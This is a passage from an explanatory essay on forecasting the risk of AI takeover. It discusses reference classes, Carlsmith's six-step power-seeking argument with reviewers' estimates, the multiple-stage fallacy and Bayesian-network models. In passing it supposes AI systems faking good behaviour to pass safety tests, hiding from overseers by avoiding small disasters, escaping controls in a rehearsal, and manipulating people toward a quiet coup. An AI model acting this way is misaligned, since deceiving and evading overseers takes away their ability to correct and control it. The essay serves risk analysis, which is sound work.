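Depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes, the risk of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the share under AI control ranged from 5% to 60%. He gives averages of 0.03% to 4% for extinction and 16% to 26% for control.

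The 26% is almost certainly a mistake. In every class, the geometric mean for the share that AI would *eventually* control is at least as high as the fifty-year value, yet the overall eventual figure he reports is only 3.3%. With the same weights, the overall fifty-year figure can't be higher than 3.3%. (The 31% for AI systems so far also looks wrong, since it is below the smallest number it is supposed to average.) Even without the 26%, the estimate for control is well above the estimate for extinction, because the arithmetic means are 16% and 4%.

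Control comes out much more likely than extinction, and most of the gap comes from classes other than the species class. The extinction classes include asteroids and supernovae, which hardly ever happen, while the control classes include the US government's spending and the share of work that machines could do. The species class gives similar figures for both, 6.7% for extinction and 6.0% for control, even though extinction requires nearly everyone to die at about the same time, while a newcomer can take land or money and leave the previous owners alive.

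Those are measures of influence, and people handed over much of it deliberately. An expected 16% share of resources also doesn't imply a 16% chance of takeover, because the expected share would be the same if AI systems ran a sixth of the economy under human direction. Freitas-Groff says that "control" could include outcomes that are good for humanity, and that the risk of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, should lie between his two sets of figures. That range would be 4% to 16% using the arithmetic means.

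### Does AI have any precedents?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, would reject the whole table. One of their arguments in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) is that existential catastrophe from AI has no usable reference class. Past frequencies are a good guide when the process behind the old cases resembles the process behind the new one. Coin tosses are ideal. Estimates of car accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the dataset, which insurers can tolerate, and the risk of geopolitical events is even harder to estimate.

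They put extinction from AI far beyond all of these. In their view, animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents are no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They republished the essay in October 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and judged the latest estimates no more rigorous than the old ones. A political scientist makes a similar argument in Hegemon's *We're all going to die* (2026), that existential threats involve uncertainty rather than measurable risk because there are no cases from which to build a distribution.

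Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids. Nobody has observed an impact big enough to end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relationship between size and frequency. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* explains that such data can outweigh whatever assumption the forecaster started with. When data can't do this, the estimate still depends on the starting assumption, which is why the engineer's jumped from 12% to 67%.

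Tetlock is now helping to collect forecasts of smaller AI disasters. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The smaller losses are observable and may provide evidence about the larger ones.

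Extrapolating from AI incidents will be hard, as Freitas-Groff found when he tried it with a database of them. The estimated yearly chance of eight billion deaths was zero under one statistical curve and about 1 in 10,000 under another, and no curve he tried passed a test of fit. A takeover also may not be a larger version of these accidents, because an AI system competent enough to take over might avoid causing small disasters that would alert people to it.

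Still, Tetlock and Dan Gardner argue that nothing is 100% unique. Their advice, set out in Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, is to ask how often things of this sort happen in situations of this sort. Tetlock's best-known example, which Narayanan and Kapoor quote, is the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

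Narayanan and Kapoor agree that uniqueness is a matter of degree. The disagreement is over whether any past events are similar enough to AI takeover to be worth counting, and Tetlock's successes don't settle that. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions in his best-known tournament mostly looked between a month and a year ahead, and the organisers picked questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and colleagues also examined forecasts over 25 years, but these were about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, and they excluded anything with a base rate of change below 5%. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

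In the chapter *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) allow for questions with no reference class, such as whether a cyberattack will leave the United States completely defenceless. In such cases they recommend stating a belief based on the available evidence, which is very different from counting past events.

 
Forecasters of a Greek exit also had the kind of feedback that takeover lacks, because negotiations fail every year.

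### Picking the class that suits

When AI fits several reference classes, people tend to choose the one that supports what they already believe. A sceptic says AI is a technology, and that people have feared many technologies but none has ended humanity. A pessimist says AI is a new intelligent species, and that humans helped drive the mammoths to extinction. Both can keep proposing new classes indefinitely, which critics call "reference-class tennis".

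Freitas-Groff thinks this objection is informative but doesn't invalidate the method. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of results may still indicate a reasonable range. The exercise also shows what a person must believe to reach a high or low number. In his table, the more weight someone puts on what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be.

That seems right, but counting past events can't settle whether AI is more like an invention or a species. The answer depends on whether AI systems will act on goals of their own, which is most of what the sceptic and the pessimist disagree about. The engineer can at least guard against her own bias by choosing her classes and weights before she calculates any percentages, and by keeping the classes whose results she dislikes.

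People can also claim to rely on past cases without having counted any. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, complains about this in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). "Outside view" originally meant only reference-class forecasting, but he found people also using it for extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared on both his list of "outside views" and his list of "inside views".

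Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20% of uses of the phrase "outside view" involve a reference class. He would use each of the other methods in some situations, but he objects that people trust them more than they should because they share a name with reference-class forecasting, which has a good reputation. If someone says "there's a bias towards doom in this community, so on the outside view I'll halve my estimate", the halving is a guess. He wants people to drop the phrase and name the method they used.

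Misuse of the term "outside view" is a fairly weak reason to give up a useful distinction, but it is easy to ask which outside view someone means. Kokotajlo also separates reference classes from analogies, which have fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, the engineer's comparison with apes is an analogy because it relies on one species. Most of the classes in Freitas-Groff's table are also analogies, at least as evidence about AI, because even those with many cases, such as car recalls, resemble AI only loosely.

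### Starting points and extreme confidence

Even loose comparisons give a forecaster a starting point and a useful check on near-certainty. Laplace's rule would give Yampolskiy's 99.99% only after 9,998 comparable cases that all ended in disaster, and a one-in-a-million chance only after about a million that all ended safely. No one has that many comparable cases for AI, so that much confidence has to come from an argument, which might be a good one, about how AI systems work and what people will do with them.

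Counting past cases helps much less with features that none of them had. People design AI and can test it first, but mammoths could do neither with the humans who hunted them, so the species class may overstate the danger. The class of inventions may understate it, because no earlier invention could make plans, copy itself or help to design its successor. Freitas-Groff expects the figures for asteroids and similar threats to be too low for AI, because killing everyone by accident is difficult and a system pursuing goals might do it more easily, but he can't work out how much too low from the asteroid figures. To adjust her 11% for any of these reasons, the engineer has to work out what would need to happen for AI to take over and how likely each part of it is.

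## Multiplying the steps of an argument

To go beyond counting past cases, the engineer can list the steps that would have to happen for AI to take over, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities. She already did this on a small scale when she compared AI with past inventions and multiplied the risk by 70%, her estimate of the chance that AI far more capable than people will exist in time.

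The method rests on the chain rule of probability. For three events A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Suppose A is that such AI exists before 2037, B is that some of it pursues goals nobody knowingly gave it, and C is that people fail to stop it. The last factor is the probability that people fail, given that the AI exists and has those goals. If a forecaster instead uses her general impression of how well people handle new technology, she is not following the rule, and her product may be far off.

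The multiplication rule is exact, but people dispute whether a forecaster's numbers are truly conditional and whether a takeover requires every step on the list.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith explained each of the numbers behind his 5%, and a dozen reviewers then criticised them, most giving their own figures for the same steps. His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by holding power over people.

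| What happens by 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
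| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% is his own 2021 forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. A reader who now expects such systems within a few years should enter a number close to 100%. That reader should also reconsider the later rows, because an early arrival leaves less time to learn how to make the systems safe.

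He gives the incentives step 80% because planning and awareness of the wider world seem necessary or very helpful for much of the work people want from AI. These abilities may also emerge as by-products of making systems more sophisticated. The other 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do that work just as well.

Carlsmith found the difficulty of building safe versions much harder to judge. Developers search for systems that score well on measured behaviour, without directly controlling what the systems aim at. He therefore expects it to be very hard to build one that would avoid seeking power in every possible circumstance. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets. Training hard against visible power-seeking might achieve that, tests should catch many faults before release, and companies fear lawsuits and public anger. A system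 could fake good behaviour to pass the tests, but this would work only if deployment served its goals and nobody detected the deception. Weighing these considerations, he assigns this step a probability of 40%.

If unsafe systems are easier to build and tempting to use, he thinks some careless developer will probably deploy one and others will follow so as not to fall behind. He still puts 35% on avoiding a trillion-dollar failure, because smaller accidents should have warned people by then and everyone has strong reasons to avoid a mistake that large. A trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, but such a failure would be far less severe than the loss of all human power, so he puts only 40% on the next step.

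Small changes to the steps make a large difference to the final probability. With low-end figures throughout, Carlsmith gets about 1%, and with high-end figures about 40%. Six equal steps of 46% multiply to 1%, six of 61% to 5%, and six of 86% to 40%. If one person puts a typical step at 61% and another puts it at 86%, they might not feel that they disagree deeply, but their final estimates could differ by a factor of eight.

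Carlsmith also restated the argument in three steps. He kept 65% for feasibility and put 35% on safe versions being much harder to build, which is lower than the 40% above because it no longer assumes strong incentives. He then gave 20% to the systems causing an existential catastrophe, for a product of 4.6%. This should be at least as high as the 5.1% from six steps, since the shorter version drops a requirement, but he regards differences this small as noise. He doubts that the exercise removed much bias, because by then he was used to thinking in six steps.

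When he raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, he gave no new figures for the separate steps. A modest increase in each of the first five steps, of 6 to 11 percentage points, would be enough to bring the product above 10%. So would raising the disempowerment step alone from 40% to 78%.

### Other people's numbers for the same steps

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, reviewed the argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He praised the reasoning but thought the resulting probability was much too low. He gave the steps of the three-step version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of the remaining 23% comes from the chance that powerful AI takes longer to arrive than he expects.

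Soares thinks people could fail to make AI safe even if doing so isn't extraordinarily hard. It only has to take longer than the time between one team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one. Carlsmith replies that he expects that period to last years. He thinks researchers would spend it studying systems that have the real problem, with help from weaker AI.

They also disagree about whether a disaster would make people respond sensibly. Soares points to the coronavirus pandemic, after which he expected that governments would not even ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith finds this example fairly compelling, but he thinks the strong reactions to the much smaller accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are evidence that people might respond. Soares adds that there may be no smaller disaster to serve as a warning, because few AI systems could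 do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith was somewhat sympathetic to this and said he was considering raising his estimate for disempowerment.

Splitting the question into steps helps to locate the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith. Soares's figure is 1.3 times Carlsmith's for feasibility, 2.7 times for the difficulty of safe versions, and almost 5 times for what happens after unsafe systems are deployed. Even if they agreed on when AI will arrive, most of the gap would remain.

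The table adds two other reviewers and a panel of superforecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo is the critic of the phrase "outside view", and Ben Garfinkel studies AI governance. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on questions that resolve within months or a few years. The company Good Judgment put Carlsmith's questions to the panel, and the table gives their median answers from May 2023.

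| Step | Carlsmith | Soares | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 77% | 30% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions much harder | 40% | 90% | 75% | 15% | 58% |
| Trillion-dollar failure | 65% | 95% | 90% | 50% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 95% | 30% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 98% | 75% | 40% |
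| *Product* | 5.1% | 69% | 44% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| *Stated overall figure* | 5% | over 77% | 65% | 0.4% | 1% |

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest overall figure of any named reviewer, 0.00002%, or one in five million. He gave a 0.1% chance to safe versions being much harder to build and a 0.5% chance to disempowerment, and those two steps alone reduce the risk by a factor of 200,000.

Multiplying the first three steps gives 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith, so they thought the dangerous situation was twice as likely to arise. But the product of their last three steps is 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his. Part of this gap comes from a disagreement about values. They gave only a 40% probability that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, a question that Carlsmith considers largely ethical. Using his 95% instead would raise the product of all six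 of their steps from 0.2% to 0.5%.

### Why the superforecasters' answers don't multiply

The superforecasters' median estimates for the steps multiply to 0.2%, but the median of their overall answers was 1%. This could happen even if each forecaster multiplied their own estimates correctly.

Suppose three forecasters judge two steps. Ann gives 20% and 90%, Bob gives 90% and 20%, and Cat gives 20% and 20%. Their products are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median product is 18%. But the median for each step is 20%, and 20% of 20% is 4%. Ann and Bob each doubt a different step, and multiplying the medians combines both doubts into an answer that matches only Cat's. With other numbers, multiplying the medians can give an answer that is too high instead.

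Individual forecasters may also have given overall answers that didn't match their own steps. Kokotajlo's steps multiply to 44%, but he deliberately answered 65%, partly because he thinks multiplying tends to give answers that are too low. Garfinkel gave his product, 0.4%, as his answer, then said it had surprised him and that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. Some superforecasters may have hesitated to go below 1%. Anyone with the individual answers could test these explanations by comparing each person's product with their overall answer.

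A supplementary question covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. If AGI arrives by 2070, the panel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%. They gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, which suggests a combined risk of roughly 2.4%. This is consistent with the 1%, since it allows another 130 years and doesn't require Carlsmith's six steps. But it makes the 0.2% seem even less representative of what the panel believed.

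The results changed Carlsmith's own view only somewhat. He hadn't found the panel's written arguments persuasive, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares suspects that the number of steps influenced Carlsmith's 5% more than the evidence did. People who want to sound reasonably uncertain put something near 50% on every step, so an argument with *n* steps gets a probability near 1 in 2^*n*. That is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares noticed a milder version of the effect in his own estimates, where his quick answers to the six-step version multiply to 69%, eight percentage points below his answer for three steps.

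Carlsmith's estimate barely changed when he went from six steps to three, whereas answering "about 50%" at every step would have made it rise eightfold. This is only a weak defence of his estimate, because he deliberately tried to keep the two versions consistent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. It makes an event look improbable by splitting it into many steps and giving each a middling probability. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%.

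By late March Trump had survived four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%. Arbital concedes that 2% may have been a reasonable forecast in 2015, since improbable things do happen. The 25% is harder to defend, because a candidate who had survived four stages was evidently stronger than Silver had supposed, and the estimates for the remaining stages should have risen accordingly.

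A more recent dispute shows how the same mistake might arise with AI. Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He named five ways in which humanity might escape disaster from misaligned superintelligence:

- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- They do, but ordinary training makes the agents safe (70%).
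- Ordinary training fails, but better methods work (70%).
- Those fail too, but near-misses frighten people into shutting the systems down (60%).
- People don't shut them down, but the systems prove unable to defeat humanity (20%).

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. He doesn't find this number comforting. He thinks a reader is much more likely to die this way than in a car accident.

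The MIRI researcher Max Harms replied that Adelstein had committed the multiple-stage fallacy, and in all three of the ways that Yudkowsky describes. (The host of a debate show raised the same objection with Adelstein in Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026).)

**Too little updating.** Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, but people who only imagine those steps rarely revise their picture of the world enough. Adelstein gives ordinary training and the better methods that come after it the same 70% chance of working. But if ordinary training has failed, the problem is probably harder than he expected, which makes the better methods less likely to work. If he lowered their chance to 40%, and the chance of a timely shutdown from 60% to 40%, the risk would become 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 7.8%, three times his figure. A causal model can represent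 this kind of hidden common factor directly, so the forecaster doesn't have to remember it at every step.

Multiplying the steps gives the probability of only the path that the forecaster described. Harms suggests several others. People might use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, one rogue system might hold the world hostage even if nearly all the rest are safe, or humans might gradually lose power by competing with AI. Adelstein considered deliberate misuse separately and gave it an 8% probability, so his total for disaster from AI is around 10%, four times the number in the headline.

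Carlsmith accepts that his 5% is a lower bound, because takeover could happen by routes that his steps leave out. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add only a percentage point or two for such cases. He told Soares that almost any story in which AI disempowers humanity also includes a trillion dollars of damage, so few routes would skip that step. The missing routes are most likely to be ones that skip the steps about incentives or difficulty.

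**Middling probabilities.** Adelstein argues that each step looks considerably uncertain from the outside view. Harms thinks this is how the fallacy happens, and uses the same habit to make survival look unlikely. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. Someone asked about the chance of surviving a year like 2093 might say that 99% sounds reasonable. But, as with the yearly risk of nuclear war, a 1% chance of extinction each year compounds to 63% over a century.

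Assuming a 99% chance of survival every year ignores what the survivors would have learned. A civilisation that has lived with superintelligence for 67 years has probably found some way to make it safe. If the yearly risk started at 1% and halved every ten years, the total over the century would be about 18% instead of 63%. Anyone who splits a question into a hundred steps has to be willing to give some of them probabilities above 99.9%.

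### Should forecasters stop multiplying?

Yudkowsky says he has never used this style of reasoning and recommends that nobody else use it. Adelstein agrees that people can make almost anything look improbable this way, but replies that they also make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, when they find a detailed story convincing and forget that every extra detail makes it less probable. He also thinks AI differs from Silver's case, because Trump's early wins made his later ones very likely, whereas misaligned AI and a lack of warnings wouldn't come close to guaranteeing that everyone dies.

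Some events do require many things to go a certain way. Carlsmith's example, in his replies to Soares, is being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives a more ordinary example, in which an AI forecaster put the chance of halving US respiratory infections by 2040 at 7%, because treatments would have to work against many viruses, pass large trials, win approval and reach most of the population. A sensible forecaster would consider each of those requirements.

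In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith said that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things it depends on. Jeff Kaufman also defended step-by-step estimates in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), after Yudkowsky had called his estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) an egregious case of the fallacy.

Combining the probabilities of several routes to disaster has a similar problem, because slightly overestimating each one can make the total much too high. If someone lists ten independent routes and gives each a 5% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 40%. Multiplying the steps of an argument leads to the opposite error when a forecaster is slightly too doubtful about each step.

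So Yudkowsky's advice seems too strong. The three errors he describes are all mistakes in applying the chain rule, and a forecaster can look for them. The engineer's original 15% may contain the same errors, but she has no way to find them there. His criticism does imply that a low product is poor evidence of low risk until somebody has checked why it is low.

### What has to go right

In Carlsmith's version, catastrophe requires six things to happen, and humanity is safe if any one of them doesn't. Soares objects that survival may have a list of requirements too. To show what such an argument looks like, he supposes that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that takes safety seriously. Someone might give these 50%, 75% and 60%. They multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival, and therefore a 77.5% chance of disaster. (Soares says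 that these aren't his own numbers.)

Carlsmith had tried stating his argument in terms of survival, and got 95%. But survival still needed only one of the steps to fail, so the 95% was the original result subtracted from 100%. Anyone who gives middling probabilities to the steps of such an argument will conclude that humanity is almost certainly safe. With six steps at 50% each, the chance of survival is 63 in 64.

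Carlsmith found Soares's version helpful, but questioned whether survival requires all three conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. If they had even a 30% chance of surviving when a condition was missing, the total would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%, which is about double the original 22.5%. Overlooking routes to survival makes the risk in Soares's example too high, just as overlooking routes to takeover makes Carlsmith's too low.

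Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, makes a related point using board games. Good players aim for a position from which they will probably win, rather than just trying to avoid losing on the next turn. For AI, that position would be a situation in which no one will deploy a system that could disempower humanity. Lifland thinks Carlsmith's steps lead readers to picture one system and ask whether it would take over, when the harder requirement is that no system ever takes over.

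The risk can depend heavily on the number of developers. If 20 developers each had an independent 3% chance of disastrously losing control of a system, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.97^20, or 46%. Lifland's own figures for the six steps multiply to 30%, and he put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%. Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good outcome would involve too many other factors, such as human misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes needs to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent them.

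This reflects a disagreement about what to expect when nobody has a good argument either way. One critic of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed very high to the critic. Someone who thinks of takeover as a very specific story about the future would find 95% confidence that it won't come true unremarkable. Working through both lists at least keeps a forecaster from settling this disagreement by accident when choosing which outcome to split into steps.

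### Choosing the steps

These criticisms suggest some rules for anyone building a chain:

1. Check that the conclusion needs each step. If it could happen without one, remove that step or estimate the other routes separately.
2. Use one step for each separate source of doubt. Two steps that would almost always succeed or fail together should be a single step.
3. Before estimating a step, imagine that the earlier ones have come true and write down what this would have taught you.
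4. Be willing to use 95% or 99%, and equally 1%, when the reasons support it.
5. Estimate the final answer directly as well, preferably on another day, and look for the cause of any large difference.
6. Write a second chain for the opposite outcome, listing what it would need.

The engineer applies this method to her question about a takeover before 2037. She keeps her 70% estimate that sufficiently capable AI will exist in time. If it does, she puts 50% on somebody deploying systems that pursue power in ways nobody intended. If both happen, she puts 30% on people permanently losing control before the deadline. The product is 10.5%. She adds 2 points for other routes, such as a gradual loss of power that nobody chose, and gets about 12%, close to the 11% she got from past cases and the 15% from the urn.

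Then she writes out the steps needed for survival. If sufficiently capable AI exists, she expects five companies to have it, and all five must avoid a disastrous loss of control. She gives each a 90% chance, so the chance that all five succeed is 0.9^5, or 59%. Multiplying the 41% chance that at least one fails by the 0.7 probability that such AI exists gives a risk of 29%, more than twice her other answer.

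At least one of her chains must be wrong. Perhaps she pictured a single company when she chose the 30%, in which case 12% is too low. Or perhaps the 29% is too high because the five companies would use similar safety methods, so if the methods work for one, they will probably work for all.

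## Building a causal model with ranges and scenarios

The engineer's two chains gave 12% and 29%, and neither included the reason several companies might fail together. To include it, she draws a diagram of the things that could vary: whether sufficiently capable AI exists before 2037, how hard such AI is to control, and whether each of five companies disastrously loses control of its system. She draws an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects, so arrows run from "how hard control is" to all five companies. Modellers call this an influence diagram. They call it a Bayesian network if it also gives each variable's probabilities for every combination of its causes' values.

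She puts a 25% chance on control being hard. If it is hard, each company has a 34% chance of failing, compared with 2% if it is easy. A company's average risk is still 10%, as in her earlier chain. But the chance that at least one of the five fails is 9.6% if control is easy (1 − 0.98⁵) and 87.5% if it is hard (1 − 0.66⁵). The weighted average is 29%, and multiplying by her 70% chance that the AI exists gives 20%. When she treated the companies as independent, the chance of at least one failure was 41%, which gave 29% after the same multiplication.

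She can also use the diagram to update her estimate as new benchmark results, safety tests or incidents come in. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists this as one of the main advantages of Bayesian networks. Suppose one company's system escapes its controls during a rehearsal, and the same 34% and 2% chances of failure apply to rehearsals. The probability that control is hard rises from 25% to 0.25 × 0.34 / 0.10, or 85%. The chance that at least one of the other four companies fails rises from 26% to 70%. In her earlier chain, that chance would have stayed at 34%, because the chain treated the companies' failures as independent.

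The engineer also has to distinguish observing an event from causing it. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who formalised Bayesian networks, later developed rules for predicting the effects of interventions. If a company chooses to delay a release, its system may be misbehaving, so she should worry more that control is hard. She learns nothing about the system if a new law forces the delay, though the extra time may reduce the risk.

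The drawback of a causal model is the number of probabilities it needs. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32, and one with ten needs 1,024. For AI takeover, most would be guesses, so a modeller has good reason to leave out weak causal links.

### One cause behind several steps

A shared cause lowered the engineer's estimate because a failure at any one of the five companies was enough to cause disaster. When disaster requires every step to happen, as in Carlsmith's argument, a shared cause raises the estimate, sometimes by a lot.

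Suppose takeover requires six steps, and each has a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance. A forecaster who averages the two will put 50% on every step. If a separate coin toss settles each step's probability, the overall risk is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If one toss settles all six, the risk is 0.9⁶, or 53%, half the time and one in a million the other half. The average is 27%, seventeen times as high as with separate tosses.

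The chain rule still works here, but only the first step has a probability of 50%. Once that step has happened, the odds are nine to one that the toss came out badly, so the second step has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The third has a probability of 89% and the last three about 90% each, and the product of all six is 27%. A forecaster who remembered to update at every step could have listed these probabilities directly.

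Real cases probably lie between these extremes. If one toss settles three of the steps and the other three are independent, the answer is 4.6%.

The most obvious candidate for a hidden cause is how hard it is to align AI with its developers' goals. If alignment is hard, safe systems will be more expensive to build, the systems that companies deploy will be more likely to seek power, and weaker AI will be less reliable at helping to fix the problem. The speed of AI progress could have a similar effect, because fast progress leaves less time for safety research and for governments to react.

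Institutions may also affect more than one step in the model. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe catastrophe as a sequence of failing barriers and warn that prevention and recovery may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. For example, a government too divided to regulate a dangerous system may also be unable to organise food supplies afterwards. They give no probability of extinction and insist that each transition in the sequence needs its own argument.

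Some causes make one step more likely and another less likely. If AI systems were obviously hard to align, for example, companies might refuse to deploy them. Suppose two steps are each equally likely to have a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, and one is high whenever the other is low. The probability of both happening is then 9%, compared with 25% if the steps were independent. So a modeller who adds a hidden cause has to argue for the direction of each effect, rather than assume that it makes every step more likely.

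### Ranges and repeated runs

The engineer isn't sure of her inputs, so she replaces the 70% chance that the AI exists with a range from 50% to 90%, and the 25% chance that control is hard with a range from 10% to 40%. She then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value from each range and calculates the risk, thousands of times. The average stays at 20%, and nine in ten results fall between 12% and 31%.

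The result moves between 12% and 29% if she varies only the chance that control is hard, and between 15% and 26% if she varies only the chance that the AI exists. She would therefore do better to read about control next than about AI timelines. But the spread reflects only her doubts about these two numbers. If the diagram is wrong, for instance because a sixth company matters or because companies copy one another's mistakes, the true answer could lie well outside that range.

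In 2023 the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project published an interactive model of this kind, built on Carlsmith's six premises. Anyone can run the model in a web browser, and its influence diagram has about 150 parts. Users set a probability for each premise with a slider, compare the product of these probabilities with those of Carlsmith's reviewers, and open the diagram to see how each part affects the next. A second section of the model covers outside-view considerations, such as how past predictions of extinction have fared, how accurate futurists tend to be, and what happened when one species became more capable than others. Users judge how strongly these point to catastrophe and how much weight they deserve against Carlsmith's argument.

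The modellers' main difficulty was that the experts disagreed so much. One might give a premise a probability of 15% and another 80%. A user can pick one expert or give each a weight. Alternatively, the model can fit a curve to the experts' answers on each premise and draw values from these curves thousands of times, with each set of values representing an imaginary expert. In one set of results, half of these imaginary experts put the risk of catastrophe below 1%, and a tenth put it above 15%.

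Yet the median of the real reviewers' products was about 9%. Much of the gap probably arises because the simulation draws each premise separately. A simulated expert can combine Soares's pessimism about alignment with Garfinkel's optimism about everything else, whereas Soares himself was pessimistic at every step and Garfinkel was fairly optimistic at nearly every one. The modellers acknowledged that the premises are probably correlated, but their diagram leaves out the kind of shared cause that turned 1.6% into 27%.

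Fellows of an AI safety research programme discussed the model at a workshop and raised other problems:

- A trillion dollars of damage is an odd stage to require. An AI system might acquire its power legally, or stage a quiet coup through manipulation and economic pressure.
- "Safe versions are much harder to build" can be true while some developers build them anyway. Their systems might then help defend against the unsafe ones, so the later premises have to cover worlds with and without such help. Several fellows wanted to split the premise into the chance that somebody builds a misaligned system and the difficulty of building an aligned one.
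- The order in which abilities arrive matters. AI that understands its situation before it can plan well might try to manipulate people, get caught and so provide a warning. AI with dangerous technical skills but little understanding could still do something terrible, such as designing and releasing a pathogen.
- The premises leave out catastrophes in which no AI system seeks power and society simply changes too fast to stay in control.

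They also recommended giving the outside view as much weight as Carlsmith's argument, which is more than the model gives it by default. The economist Tyler Cowen had complained that nobody had a mathematical model of how AI would end the world, and one reader doubted that he would accept this one. An economist would want the model to include the incentives of AI companies, regulators and the AI systems themselves, and the behaviour that follows from those incentives, but this model's inputs are experts' opinions.

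### Does more doubt mean less risk?

Froolow, a pseudonymous health economist, argued in 2022 that people overestimate the risk from AI because they ignore the uncertainty in each step. Froolow surveyed 42 readers of forums where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps, but without his 2070 deadline, and the analysis assumed that advanced AI gets built. Multiplying the typical answers gave an 18.7% risk that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe.

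Froolow then ran a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. A single low answer makes the whole product low, and the other answers can't make up for it, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Froolow's headline estimate was 1.6%.

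Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to study why we see no aliens. Suppose God tossed a coin and made ten billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, yet nobody should be surprised to find no aliens, because there was a 50% chance of that. Froolow thought the risk from AI might "dissolve" in a similar way.

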